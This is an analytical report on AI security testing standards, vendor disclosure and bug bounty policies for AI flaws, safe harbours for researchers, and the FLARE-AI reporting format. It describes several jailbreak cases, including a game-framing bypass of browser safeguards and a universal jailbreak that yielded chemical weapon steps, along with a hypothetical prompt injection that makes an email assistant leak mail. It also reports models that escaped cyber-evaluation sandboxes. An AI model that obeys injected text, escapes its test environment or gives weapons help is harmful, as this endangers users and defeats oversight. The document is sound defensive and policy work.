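**The standards give much less guidance on testing for poisoning, model extraction and membership inference.** Part 8 leaves out poisoning. For poisoned models, the OWASP AI Exchange relies mainly on checking that a model still meets its acceptance criteria on normal inputs. This can reveal general damage, but a backdoor is designed not to change how the model behaves on those inputs. The guidance on document search includes a test in which someone plants or edits documents, but this changes the material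 given to the model, not its training.

Coverage also varies with the type of data. The chapter reviews five open-source tools for predictive AI, and only two, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Armory, support tables and audio as well as text and images. Of those two, only the toolbox supports XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three popular libraries for modelling tabular data such as credit applications. A bank can therefore find software to attack its own model, but no procedure in the chapter covers links between columns, such as the one between a loan's size and its monthly payment.

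Speech is slightly better covered. Both tools can attack speech recognition, and the evasion procedure includes suggested limits in decibels and an instruction to allow for background noise. But the procedure sets no standard limit, so two laboratories could choose different ones and reach different conclusions about the same voice assistant.

The documents do not fully cover how to test recommenders. The OWASP AI Exchange names them as an example of predictive AI, and the Part 8 proposal includes them among the uses of text-to-text systems. But many recommenders learn from clicks and purchases and never receive a prompt. An attacker could manipulate one of these by creating hundreds of fake accounts over several months, and neither the evasion procedure nor a set of hostile prompts would test for this attack.

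Part 2 defines supervised learning but not reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The task lists for the toolbox and Armory contain classification, object detection and speech recognition, but not control of a robot or vehicle over many steps. An attack on such a system may need to disturb a whole sequence of observations, so counting wrong labels would not measure its effect.

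There is more guidance on testing groups of agents, but no settled method. OWASP recommends forging messages between agents, impersonating one of them, and checking whether a compromised assistant can influence the agent that gives it work. These are useful ideas for tests, but they don't specify how many agents to include, how long the test should run, or who is responsible when every agent follows its own rules and the group still causes harm.

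### Where the guidance conflicts

The meaning of "red teaming" varies among these documents. Part 8 limits it to attacks through prompts and includes harms such as bias and misinformation. OWASP also includes attacks on training data and the copying of models, but concentrates on security. A company that says it "red-teamed" its assistant could have done either, so a customer concerned about poisoned data would have to ask whether the company tested for it.

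The documents also conflict over how large a change is permitted. The European draft for Article 15 defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, whereas the OWASP procedure allows unlimited changes in one part of a picture. The OWASP approach suits road signs better, since a driver can see a sticker and still read the sign.

Testers must also decide how much knowledge to give the attacker. RobustBench gives the attacker full access to every model, but OWASP lets a tester skip attacks that need the parameters if a real attacker is unlikely to get them. Full access makes scores easier to compare and covers the case where the model later leaks, while limited access gives a better estimate of the current risk. A report could include both results if it labels them clearly.

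The rules on who may test are looser than those on what to test. HackerOne, which sells independent testing, points out in *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* that EN 304 223 recommends independent testers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outside assessments can confirm developers' claims and add independence and expertise, but only "where appropriate" and alongside assessments by the developers' own staff. That leaves the developer to decide when an outsider is needed. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the conditions for independent evaluation rather than any particular attack, so an evaluator could combine it with one of the methods in the table.

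### Keeping a test contained

A security test can itself cause harm if the system being tested can reach the outside world. In 2026, more than one developer reported that models under cyber evaluation had reached outside organisations through misconfigured tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions that OpenAI models escaped and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

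The guidance does little to prevent this. Part 2 notes that each stage of testing usually has its own environment, but this does not limit what that environment may connect to. The OWASP AI Exchange lists escape by an agent as a threat to test for, but its procedures for agents and prompt injection have no step for isolating the test. They require the tester to use the same tools, permissions and configuration as in production, which makes the result more realistic but may give a hijacked agent real powers.

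The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together public AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute announced it in July as the network's first best-practice document. It leaves the configuration of sandboxes (closed-off test environments) to other documents, although it was an obvious place for such rules. It also excludes red teaming and evaluations of agents, the tests in which isolation matters most.

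An isolated test can still be useful. To test whether the email assistant leaks a secret, the tester can run a private mail server that accepts messages for any address and delivers none of them. The assistant then has the same tools as in the real product, and the tester can see where each message would have gone. The mailbox should contain only invented emails, and any passwords in it should work only inside the test.

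A standard could require a few such measures for any type of AI. The tester would list every outside connection, block those the test does not need, and try to escape the test environment before the model is run in it. This last step would resemble OWASP's advice to check that a product's controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. The tester should store logs where the agent cannot change them, and a named person should be able to stop the test at any time.

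The details would still depend on the system. An image classifier on its own can produce only a label, so it hardly needs a closed network, but a road test with altered signs needs a closed road. An agent that looks for weaknesses in other computers needs the strictest barrier. The tester should assume that the agent may attack that barrier, since its task in the test is to find a way through computer defences.

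## Which reports AI developers accept and how they protect the people who make them

Outside researchers find weaknesses that a developer's own tests miss, but this helps only if the developer accepts their reports. Researchers also need to know whether testing a product could lead to a lawsuit or a closed account. Developers' policies differ widely on both points, and one developer may treat two findings in the same product differently.

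### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 vendors. They took the vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a market research company, in nine categories, including generative AI apps, code assistants and data science platforms. They counted each company once, even if it had several products. They looked for each vendor's reporting policy in the standard file that websites use for security contacts, on the main bug bounty platforms (which handle programmes that pay for valid reports) and through web searches.

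A study of 264 vendors found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of them (36%). The other 168 had policies, though 21 of these were little more than an email address. Only 48 vendors, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI problems. Companies that supply models did so most often, at 48%. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no reporting channel.

The team then divided the AI passages in the 48 policies into 422 units and sorted them by topic. Two researchers independently sorted 100 of the units and agreed closely. The counts for six kinds of problem were as follows.

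| Problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's summary gives 17% for hallucination, but its counts work out to 14%. One passage also gives 42% for harmful output instead of 45%.

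The small numbers are a bigger problem than these slips. Each percentage is a share of the policies that mention the problem, not of all 264 vendors. The 80% for adversarial examples is based on five mentions, so one different decision would have made it 60% or 100%. At most ten vendors, under 4% of the sample, explicitly accepted prompt injection, although the reported figure is 71%.

Vendors were more consistent when they described a problem by the damage it caused. They put unauthorised data access in scope all nine times they mentioned it, and bypassed permissions all eight times.

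Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive vendors (46)** say how to report AI problems. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain in some detail what they want. Another 29, such as Apple and Nvidia, mostly add AI products or attack names to an existing list. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.
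- **Silent vendors (115)** have a policy or contact that does not mention AI. Some accept such reports anyway. The code editor Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run programs.
- **Restrictive vendors (103)** are mainly the 96 with no reporting channel. Only seven explicitly refuse AI reports.

"Restrictive" is a misleading name for a group in which most members may never have considered the question. The profiles also don't quite match the earlier count of 48 vendors with a stated position on AI, because the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53.

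Among the bug bounties that accepted AI reports and published their rewards, 20 paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine paid more than they did for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe ordinary flaw.

The team also compared the policies with the public incidents described earlier and with 260 research papers from four security conferences. Vendors and academics both concentrated on technical attacks, but model theft and adversarial examples made up less than 10% of the incidents, compared with 41% for harmful or false content. Vendors were also late to address some attacks. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor said it accepted such reports until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

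Piao and colleagues acknowledge that this delay does not prove neglect. A general policy may already have covered a stolen model, and outsiders cannot see private bounty programmes or internal testing. Established products are also more likely to appear on the Gartner lists, so small firms that build on somebody else's model are probably under-represented. The policies date from August 2025 at the latest, and some have changed since.

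### Why developers exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI and Google both stress that jailbreaks have no straightforward fix, and Google has said that complete mitigation may be infeasible. But only two vendors gave the lack of a patch as a reason for excluding any AI problem. Eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five cited poor reproducibility, and four considered the risk low.

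The number of possible reports is another difficulty. An attacker can reword a jailbreak in countless ways, so a company that paid for every version could spend a lot of money learning about one weakness. Someone also has to read each report and judge whether the model's answer is dangerous, which takes an expert when the subject is biology or chemistry.

People may also disagree about the harm, even when they agree on what the model did. In 2026, the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of a report describing a way to get the model's help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* argues that the technique gave attackers little they did not already have. In the company's tests, many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one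 demonstration of an attack.

### The critics' reply

Critics argue that these difficulties do not justify the present arrangements. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that many developers have no official way to report jailbreaks, that existing bounties require secrecy, and that developers grade the severity of findings about their own products. Both have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

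They reject the claim that jailbreaks always need a long-term solution, because some methods let a developer block a class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. This is a fair argument against ignoring reports, but it doesn't show that a developer can block the next class. A company can reasonably say that it will never eliminate jailbreaks and still want reports of particularly dangerous ones.

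Some of their evidence that reporting routes are missing is first-hand. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. The two also tried the reporting buttons in Google's product, which let a user label an answer as unsafe but not explain the method that produced it. One email is not enough to judge how SpaceXAI handles reports in general, but anyone can check the limits of Google's buttons.

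**The case against secrecy is strongest once a fix exists.** Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's equivalent covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications with a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy protects the public before a fix, since a working jailbreak could help somebody build a weapon. After a fix, it also hides how often safeguards fail and how long fixes take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They also want exceptions that let researchers inform governments and other developers.

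A developer that advertises how well its model withstands testing has a reason to give a successful jailbreak a low grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a published grading guide and appeals to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert but would publish statistics on how often it did so. The Fable 5 dispute shows why this would help both sides. Anthropic named the weaker models it used for comparison, which makes its argument more credible, but outsiders could not repeat the comparison without the original report. An independent grader with access to the report could have confirmed or rejected Anthropic's assessment.

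They go too far, however, in saying that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic invites anyone to email it about jailbreaks, though it makes far fewer promises to people who do than to people who report ordinary security bugs.

### Several routes into one company

By August 2026, Anthropic accepted reports through at least four routes. The table draws on the May 2026 rules of Anthropic's public bug bounty, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description of the newest programme.

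| Route | What it accepts | Who can use it | Reward | What the reporter may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Almost anyone, except people under sanctions | Money for valid reports | The flaw, once Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Email address | Jailbreaks and other model safety problems | Anyone | None stated | No separate rule stated |
| Model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Up to $35,000 | Only that the programme exists and that they take part, unless Anthropic agrees to more |
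| Cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | Anyone | None | The finding, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

The last route shows that a developer can accept jailbreak reports from strangers without a secrecy agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it because of government pressure, not because cyberattacks are more serious than biological ones. The biological bounty may also require secrecy because Anthropic gives participants the harmful questions that a jailbreak must answer, and it has good reason not to let those circulate.

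Anthropic says in its account of Fable 5's safeguards that the cyber programme does not cover getting the model to reveal its system prompt (its standing instructions), because the company publishes those instructions itself. A company that keeps its instructions confidential might decide differently.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI runs a bounty for biological and similar dangers that also requires researchers to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. OpenAI also has a network of outside testers, but it chooses the members and commissions the work, so researchers cannot use the network to submit unsolicited findings. In August 2025, Microsoft had a separate severity table for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had revised its AI terms more often than any other vendor,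 mainly to change how it assessed reports and what it paid for them.

### The UK proposal for safeguard bypasses

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute have looked at how to adapt ordinary vulnerability disclosure to jailbreaks, which they call safeguard bypasses. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* explores how far cyber security methods can help. The two agencies distinguish safeguard bypass bounty programmes, which pay for reports, from safeguard bypass disclosure programmes. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, their advice draws on the institute's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest and evaluating safeguards, and on the NCSC's own research.

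The agencies think such programmes could keep safeguards effective after release and give more researchers a reason to practise and cooperate. But they say the developer must already manage security and disclosure well, or it may mishandle the reports it asked for. For example, a start-up that takes three months to answer a report of an ordinary bug would probably be no faster to answer one about a jailbreak.

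Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three principles for developers that meet the condition:

1. Define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
2. Review the safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses already found before inviting outsiders.
3. Make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

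For the email assistant, a clear scope might list 20 forbidden requests and require a jailbreak to work on 15 of them. A saved conversation with its own number would let the developer repeat the attack without guessing which messages came before it. These modest steps would address two common reasons for exclusion: unclear impact and poor reproducibility.

The agencies also warn that handling reports can take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They leave six questions open: what else to borrow from cyber security, what incentives participants need, how developers should fix the weaknesses, how companies should cooperate on attacks that work on several models, how to judge severity without knowing where a model is used, and how public a programme should be. Because these include most of the points on which developers and their critics disagree,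 the proposal is more useful as advice on running a programme than as a standard for making programmes consistent.

### Legal risks for testers

Looking for a jailbreak usually means asking for output that the product's terms of use forbid, so the company may close the tester's account or sue. Computer misuse laws add to the risk because they generally punish unauthorised access, and a company might argue that a tester who broke its terms had no authorisation.

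In 2022, the US Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer-misuse law. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounties, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. For example, a tester who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not have found a security flaw. The policy also covers only criminal prosecution, so companies can still sue researchers.

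US copyright law creates a separate risk for researchers because section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical protections. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the US Copyright Office took the view that the section does not apply to several common AI testing techniques. Researchers can cite this view in their defence, but the office granted no exemption, and the section may still cover other techniques.

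A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection when researchers examined their policies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* sets out the same researchers' proposal for a legal safe harbour, which protects testers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects their accounts. A researcher whose account is closed cannot finish the test or check whether a repair works.

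### HackerOne's safe harbour

HackerOne (2026) announced standard wording for AI research on 20 January. According to HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts it makes three promises about good-faith research on its own AI systems:

- It will exempt the research, on a limited basis, from terms of service and usage policies that would get in the way.
- It will not sue the researcher or report them to the authorities, even for bypassing technical protections on the AI system in scope.
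- If somebody else takes legal action, it will, on request, help to make known that the research was in good faith.

The definition of good-faith research includes testing for an "unintended outcome" as well as for a vulnerability. This is broader than HackerOne's older statement for ordinary security research and could cover the chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The tester must try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. A tester may breach the definition by demanding payment before handing over a finding, taking sensitive data, or copying a model to build a competing product.

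The statement binds only the company that adopts it. If a small firm builds an email assistant on another developer's model, the firm can promise not to sue, but the model's developer could still close the researcher's account. The adopting company also does not expressly promise to keep accounts open, although the exemption from the terms removes an obvious reason for closing one.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that adopting the statement also does not change what a bounty covers, so a company could display the safe-harbour badge and still refuse jailbreak reports. It is not entirely clear whether the statement would protect a tester who looked for those jailbreaks. Its definition of research is broad enough to include this testing, but its promise about bypassing protections refers to systems "in scope". HackerOne advises researchers who are unsure to ask first.

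New programmes on HackerOne have the older safe harbour by default, but companies must opt in to the one for AI. In its announcement, HackerOne lists well-known customers, including Anthropic, but does not say which had adopted the AI safe harbour. The field for it is empty in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy. An earlier Anthropic programme is marked as covered by the older safe harbour, but that programme is now closed and Anthropic has moved its reports to the public bounty. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to CyberScoop's request for comment in January.

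In its safe-harbour clause, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, but Anthropic alone decides what counts as good faith. HackerOne recommends against this and says the two sides should try to agree, or else look to best practice. Anthropic's clause also doesn't exempt researchers from the usage policy or offer help if a third party sues. GitHub's bounty terms go further by treating research that follows its policy as authorised under US computer-misuse and copyright law, and by providing a limited exemption from its site rules.

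Across the 264 vendors sampled, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had some kind of safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others. Those shares amount to about 54 vendors, or one in five. Many of the clauses were probably written for ordinary hacking, so fewer are likely to clearly protect people who search for jailbreaks.

Security researchers who use AI models in their work face a related gap in legal protection. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten US state bills on advanced AI, four of them already law, and found that none contained a safe harbour for authorised research of this kind.

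### Two findings in one assistant

Suppose the maker of the imaginary email assistant uses Anthropic's May 2026 bounty rules, and a researcher finds two weaknesses in the assistant. A hostile message makes it forward private mail to an outside address, and a jailbreak typed by the user makes it write convincing phishing emails.

The researcher sends the forwarded mail to the public bounty programme. Its rules require reproducible steps and a working demonstration, and they forbid attacks on other people's accounts, so the researcher opens two accounts, fills one with invented messages, and attacks it from the other. If the attack works only sometimes, the researcher should state how often, for example "6 of 50 attempts", because the company may otherwise try it once, see nothing and close the case.

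The company may still put the report in the wrong category, because its rules do not mention prompt injection and exclude problems with "model content and responses". A report headed "the model obeys hidden text" could fall under that exclusion. One headed "a stranger can read a user's private mail" is harder to reject because it describes a breach of confidentiality. If the company accepts the report, it should acknowledge it within three business days, keep the researcher informed and consider a reward. The researcher can publish after written confirmation and has the company's conditional promise not to sue.

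The jailbreak is out of scope for the bounty, so the researcher emails the company enough detail to reproduce it. The rules mention no reward for reports sent this way. The deadline for a reply and the safe harbour may not apply, because both belong to a policy that excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, adds to the uncertainty because it excludes adversarial testing of models but invites people to report jailbreaks. A cautious researcher would ask for written permission before testing further.

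The jailbreak might also work on many other requests, including some about biological weapons. The researcher could then apply for the model safety bounty and perhaps earn up to $35,000, but would first have to sign the non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's public bounty rules allow researchers to report similar flaws to other companies, but the agreement forbids disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without consent. A researcher who suspects that the same jailbreak works on a rival's model should find out before signing whether they could still report it to that company.

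The two findings may also depend on each other. For example, the assistant might refuse to forward private mail unless the hostile message includes the jailbreak. The bounty rules call for one vulnerability per report but allow a chain when the researcher needs it to demonstrate the impact, so the researcher can include the jailbreak in the bounty report as one step in the leak. The company might then fix the leak by requiring the user to confirm every outgoing message. The jailbreak would still work for anyone who wanted a phishing email, so the researcher should send the separate report as well.

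## A common report format and a route to every affected developer

The hostile message that caused the leak in the email assistant could also work on a rival company's assistant, especially if both use the same language model. In summer 2026, for example, the security company LayerX disclosed a way to make AI-powered web browsers ignore their safeguards, using methods such as convincing the underlying model that it was playing a game. The affected browsers included OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, according to *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026). LayerX says the companies have fixed the problem.

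Anyone who finds a flaw like this usually has to tell each developer separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. The finder may not know whom to tell, because companies often build models into their products without announcing it. Developers could pass reports on to one another, but they gain little from warning competitors, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they do so.

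### The 2025 proposal

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 researchers, proposes a shared system. It calls for safe harbours and broader bounties, but its main contributions to disclosure are a standard report format and a centre to distribute the reports. Two of the researchers, Longpre and Appel, summarise the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

The standard AI Flaw Report identifies the system, gives the times of the tests, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies the flaw violates. Tags help the recipient decide how urgently to respond. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also include how often the unwanted output appears for relevant prompts.

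The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would receive each report and send it to everyone involved in the repair, including data suppliers and system developers. Finland's cyber security centre acted as a similar go-between for Heartbleed, but everyone affected by that bug could install the same corrected version of OpenSSL. Three email assistants with the same prompt injection problem might need three different repairs. If one maker publishes details of the problem as soon as its own repair is ready, it exposes the other two makers' customers.

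### Twelve reporting systems compared

Some of the same researchers then built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source website and report format, and presented it at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems. These seven show the range.

| System | Reports it accepts | Total fields | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
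|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bug bounty form | OpenAI's systems | 7 | 4 | No |
| Google's AI form | Google's systems | 10–12 | 8–9 | No |
| Anthropic's disclosure form | Anthropic's systems | 9–20 | 5 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any AI system | 19 | 7 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any system | 28–45 | 18–20 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any AI system | 53 | 15 | No |

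Only three of the 12 forms allowed anonymous reports, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. The researchers examined the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some have changed since. One of the 12, from the OECD, is a framework that some governments use internally, so the public cannot submit reports through it.

Even a long form can omit details that developers need. Developers told the team that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, and whether the reporter reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms record only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Recipients also wanted to know whether a flaw was already public, since that affects how urgently they must act, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms included this question.

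Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The largest group was 14 academics, followed by nine people from AI developers, and four came from CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. The survey and the consultation together pointed to five problems:

- Reporters often can't find the right channel or tell what will happen to a report.
- Each system has its own scope and its own categories of flaw and harm.
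- Forms collect different information and often omit details that recipients need.
- Recipients rarely share reports, and there is no common format that software can read.
- Few forms explain what to do when the evidence itself may be illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse material.

Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted a detailed one. Child safety specialists also worried that a form with free text and file uploads could itself spread illegal material.

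### How the FLARE-AI form works

The form has eight steps. In the first, the reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types, most naturally read as follows.

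| | Someone could use it maliciously | No malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

These answers also decide which later questions appear. For instance, a reporter sees questions about an attacker's methods only if malicious use is plausible.

In the second step, the reporter identifies the affected system and can give contact details. The rest of the form covers the flaw's effects, a description of the flaw, evidence, policies the flaw may violate, and plans for publication. The questions about effects come before the description to help the reporter decide what to write. Reporters rate harm to individuals separately from harm to society, because a model's flattery might do each user little harm but add up to a serious problem across millions of users.

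The form requires only six fields: a reporter identifier, the system, the classification, a description, the kinds of impact and a timestamp. A detailed report can have up to 30. The identifier can presumably be a pseudonym, since the form allows anonymous reports.

In the last step, the reporter downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. The site suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, so naming a particular model adds its developer to the list. The site does not store reports by default, so the reporter keeps control of them.

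The download is in JSON, a text format in which every piece of information has a label, so a recipient's software can find the product version without interpreting prose. A second version, JSON-LD, adds identifying links. If two reports link to the same model's web page, software can match them even if the reporters wrote the model's name differently. Longpre and colleagues also describe conversions into the formats of CERT/CC and several databases, which would save recipients from retyping reports.

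Reports in a common format can still contain inconsistent answers. The paper's sample report describes how researchers recovered part of the internal parameters of OpenAI models. It classifies the weakness as having caused real-world harm, although the researchers found it by testing. It also lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but the description gives results for two other models. Software would still send the report to the right company, but could file it under the wrong model.

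### A sample report on the email assistant

Suppose a researcher finds that the same hostile message works on two companies' email assistants, A and B. A completed report might look like this invented example.

| Field | Answer | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | No harm yet; an attacker could use it; no child sexual abuse material | Yes |
| Reporter | A pseudonym, plus an email address for questions | Only the identifier |
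| Systems | Assistant A, web version 4.2; assistant B, phone app 1.9 | Yes |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:00 to 17:30 UTC | Yes |
| Impact | Loss of confidentiality for users of both products | Yes |
| Description | When the user asks for a summary, a stranger's message makes the assistant forward private mail | Yes |
| Steps to reproduce | Plant an invented secret in a test mailbox, send the attached message from another account, ask for a summary | No |
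| Frequency | 6 of 50 attempts on A and 3 of 50 on B, each in a fresh mailbox | No |
| Evidence | The hostile message and logs of both tests | No |
| Publication | Not yet public; a summary planned after 90 days | No |
| Recipients | The makers of A and B, the developer of A's model, CERT/CC | Chosen by the reporter |

With only the required fields, the two makers would learn that a leak exists but would not have the hostile message to test or know how often it works. The 2025 proposal put reproduction steps in every report. Making them optional makes sense for an ordinary user who saw something alarming once, but a report classified as a vulnerability should probably include them.

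The sample is also missing the name of the model that runs inside assistant B. The researcher doesn't know it, so no form could collect it, and the site can't suggest that model's developer as a recipient. Somebody has to ask the maker of B which model it uses.

### What happens at CERT/CC

CERT/CC can do this through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, its web platform for handling disclosures. Anyone can also report directly to VINCE. According to the law firm Steptoe, they can report anonymously or leave contact details if they want to join the discussions with vendors.

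FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Analysts from CERT/CC and its sister group, the AI Security Incident Response Team, review each report. If they think disclosure is warranted, they arrange it with the affected developers, vendors and integrators (firms that build other companies' components into their own products). They can also issue a CVE number and publish a vulnerability note to warn users.

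For the email assistants, an analyst could contact both makers, find out which model is inside B, bring in the model's developer, and check whether other products have the same weakness. The analyst could also get everyone to agree on a publication date. If A's maker needs two weeks to fix the weakness and B's needs ten, somebody has to decide how long A's maker should stay silent.

In 2024 CERT/CC published lessons from coordinating disclosures for AI and machine-learning systems, and Longpre and Appel cite that work as one of the foundations of their standard report. During the FLARE-AI consultation, coordination bodies asked for the form to be compatible with existing lists of software weaknesses. They found the term "real-world" ambiguous as a way to separate incidents from possible flaws. They also wanted a field for any organisations the reporter had already told. Without that field,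 two coordinators could approach the same company about the same flaw and propose different deadlines.

Only some FLARE-AI reports belong in VINCE, which CISA uses for its own disclosure programme. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* describes the agency's legal authority over security vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure. The law defines a security vulnerability as an attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help somebody defeat a security control. The leaking assistant may well qualify if it serves a power company or a hospital. A biased credit score would not, so a reporter would do better to send that report to the bank and an incident database.

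### Commitments and results

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues wrote that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For any other recipient, it gave the reporter a list of destinations and a file to send.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all contributed to the design of the form, but that does not commit them to accepting reports through it or acting on them. Longpre and colleagues say that several organisations have committed to connecting their systems. The link to VINCE seems to be the most advanced, since Carnegie Mellon names the engineer who worked on it.

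Evidence that the form works comes mostly from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. These sessions helped identify confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, but they did not measure whether reports reached more developers or led to faster repairs. The paper leaves those questions to future research. Nobody appears to have published a count of reports or repairs since the launch.

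A fair trial would not be difficult. One group of researchers could report a set of known flaws through FLARE-AI while another used the developers' own forms. The team could then compare how long each group took and how many of the flaws the recipients could reproduce.

### Poor reports, leaks and silence

Jessica Ji of CSET called FLARE-AI "a really good initiative" in Knight's article. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, thought many developers could use it, but warned that such schemes may receive too many minor reports and need the backing of credible organisations.

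A broad form makes a flood of reports more likely because it accepts any flaw from anyone and requires no evidence. The argument for breadth is that people who can't tell a vulnerability from a hazard would otherwise give up or choose the wrong form. That is a good reason to accept every kind of flaw at the start, provided recipients can filter what reaches them. However, the filter relies on the reporters' own classifications, and even the paper's sample contains a doubtful classification.

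Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that many people might report the same jailbreak with slightly different wording, and suggested software that compares meaning instead of exact text. If one hostile message worked on assistants A and B, the two reports would look like duplicates to such software. It should group them without closing either, because each developer has to repair its own product.

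Sending a report to many recipients also increases the chance of a leak. If each of 12 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak before developers have fixed it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. FLARE-AI avoids creating a central store of reports that attackers could steal, but every recipient still has a copy.

One solution is to send different recipients different amounts of detail. The FLARE-AI design would give developers the full technical information and incident databases only what can be made public. OpenAI proposed a more developed version for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that under this plan each participant would get only the details its job requires, and early access would depend on an organisation's role in protecting others, the time it needs to act, and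 whether it can handle sensitive information.

This suits the email leak, because the makers need the hostile message, while a description after the repair is enough for a database. It is less helpful for jailbreaks that can be described in a sentence. Anyone told that a browser drops its safeguards when it treats a task as a game already knows most of the LayerX method. The reporter of a dangerous jailbreak should therefore probably contact CERT/CC and the affected developers before the databases.

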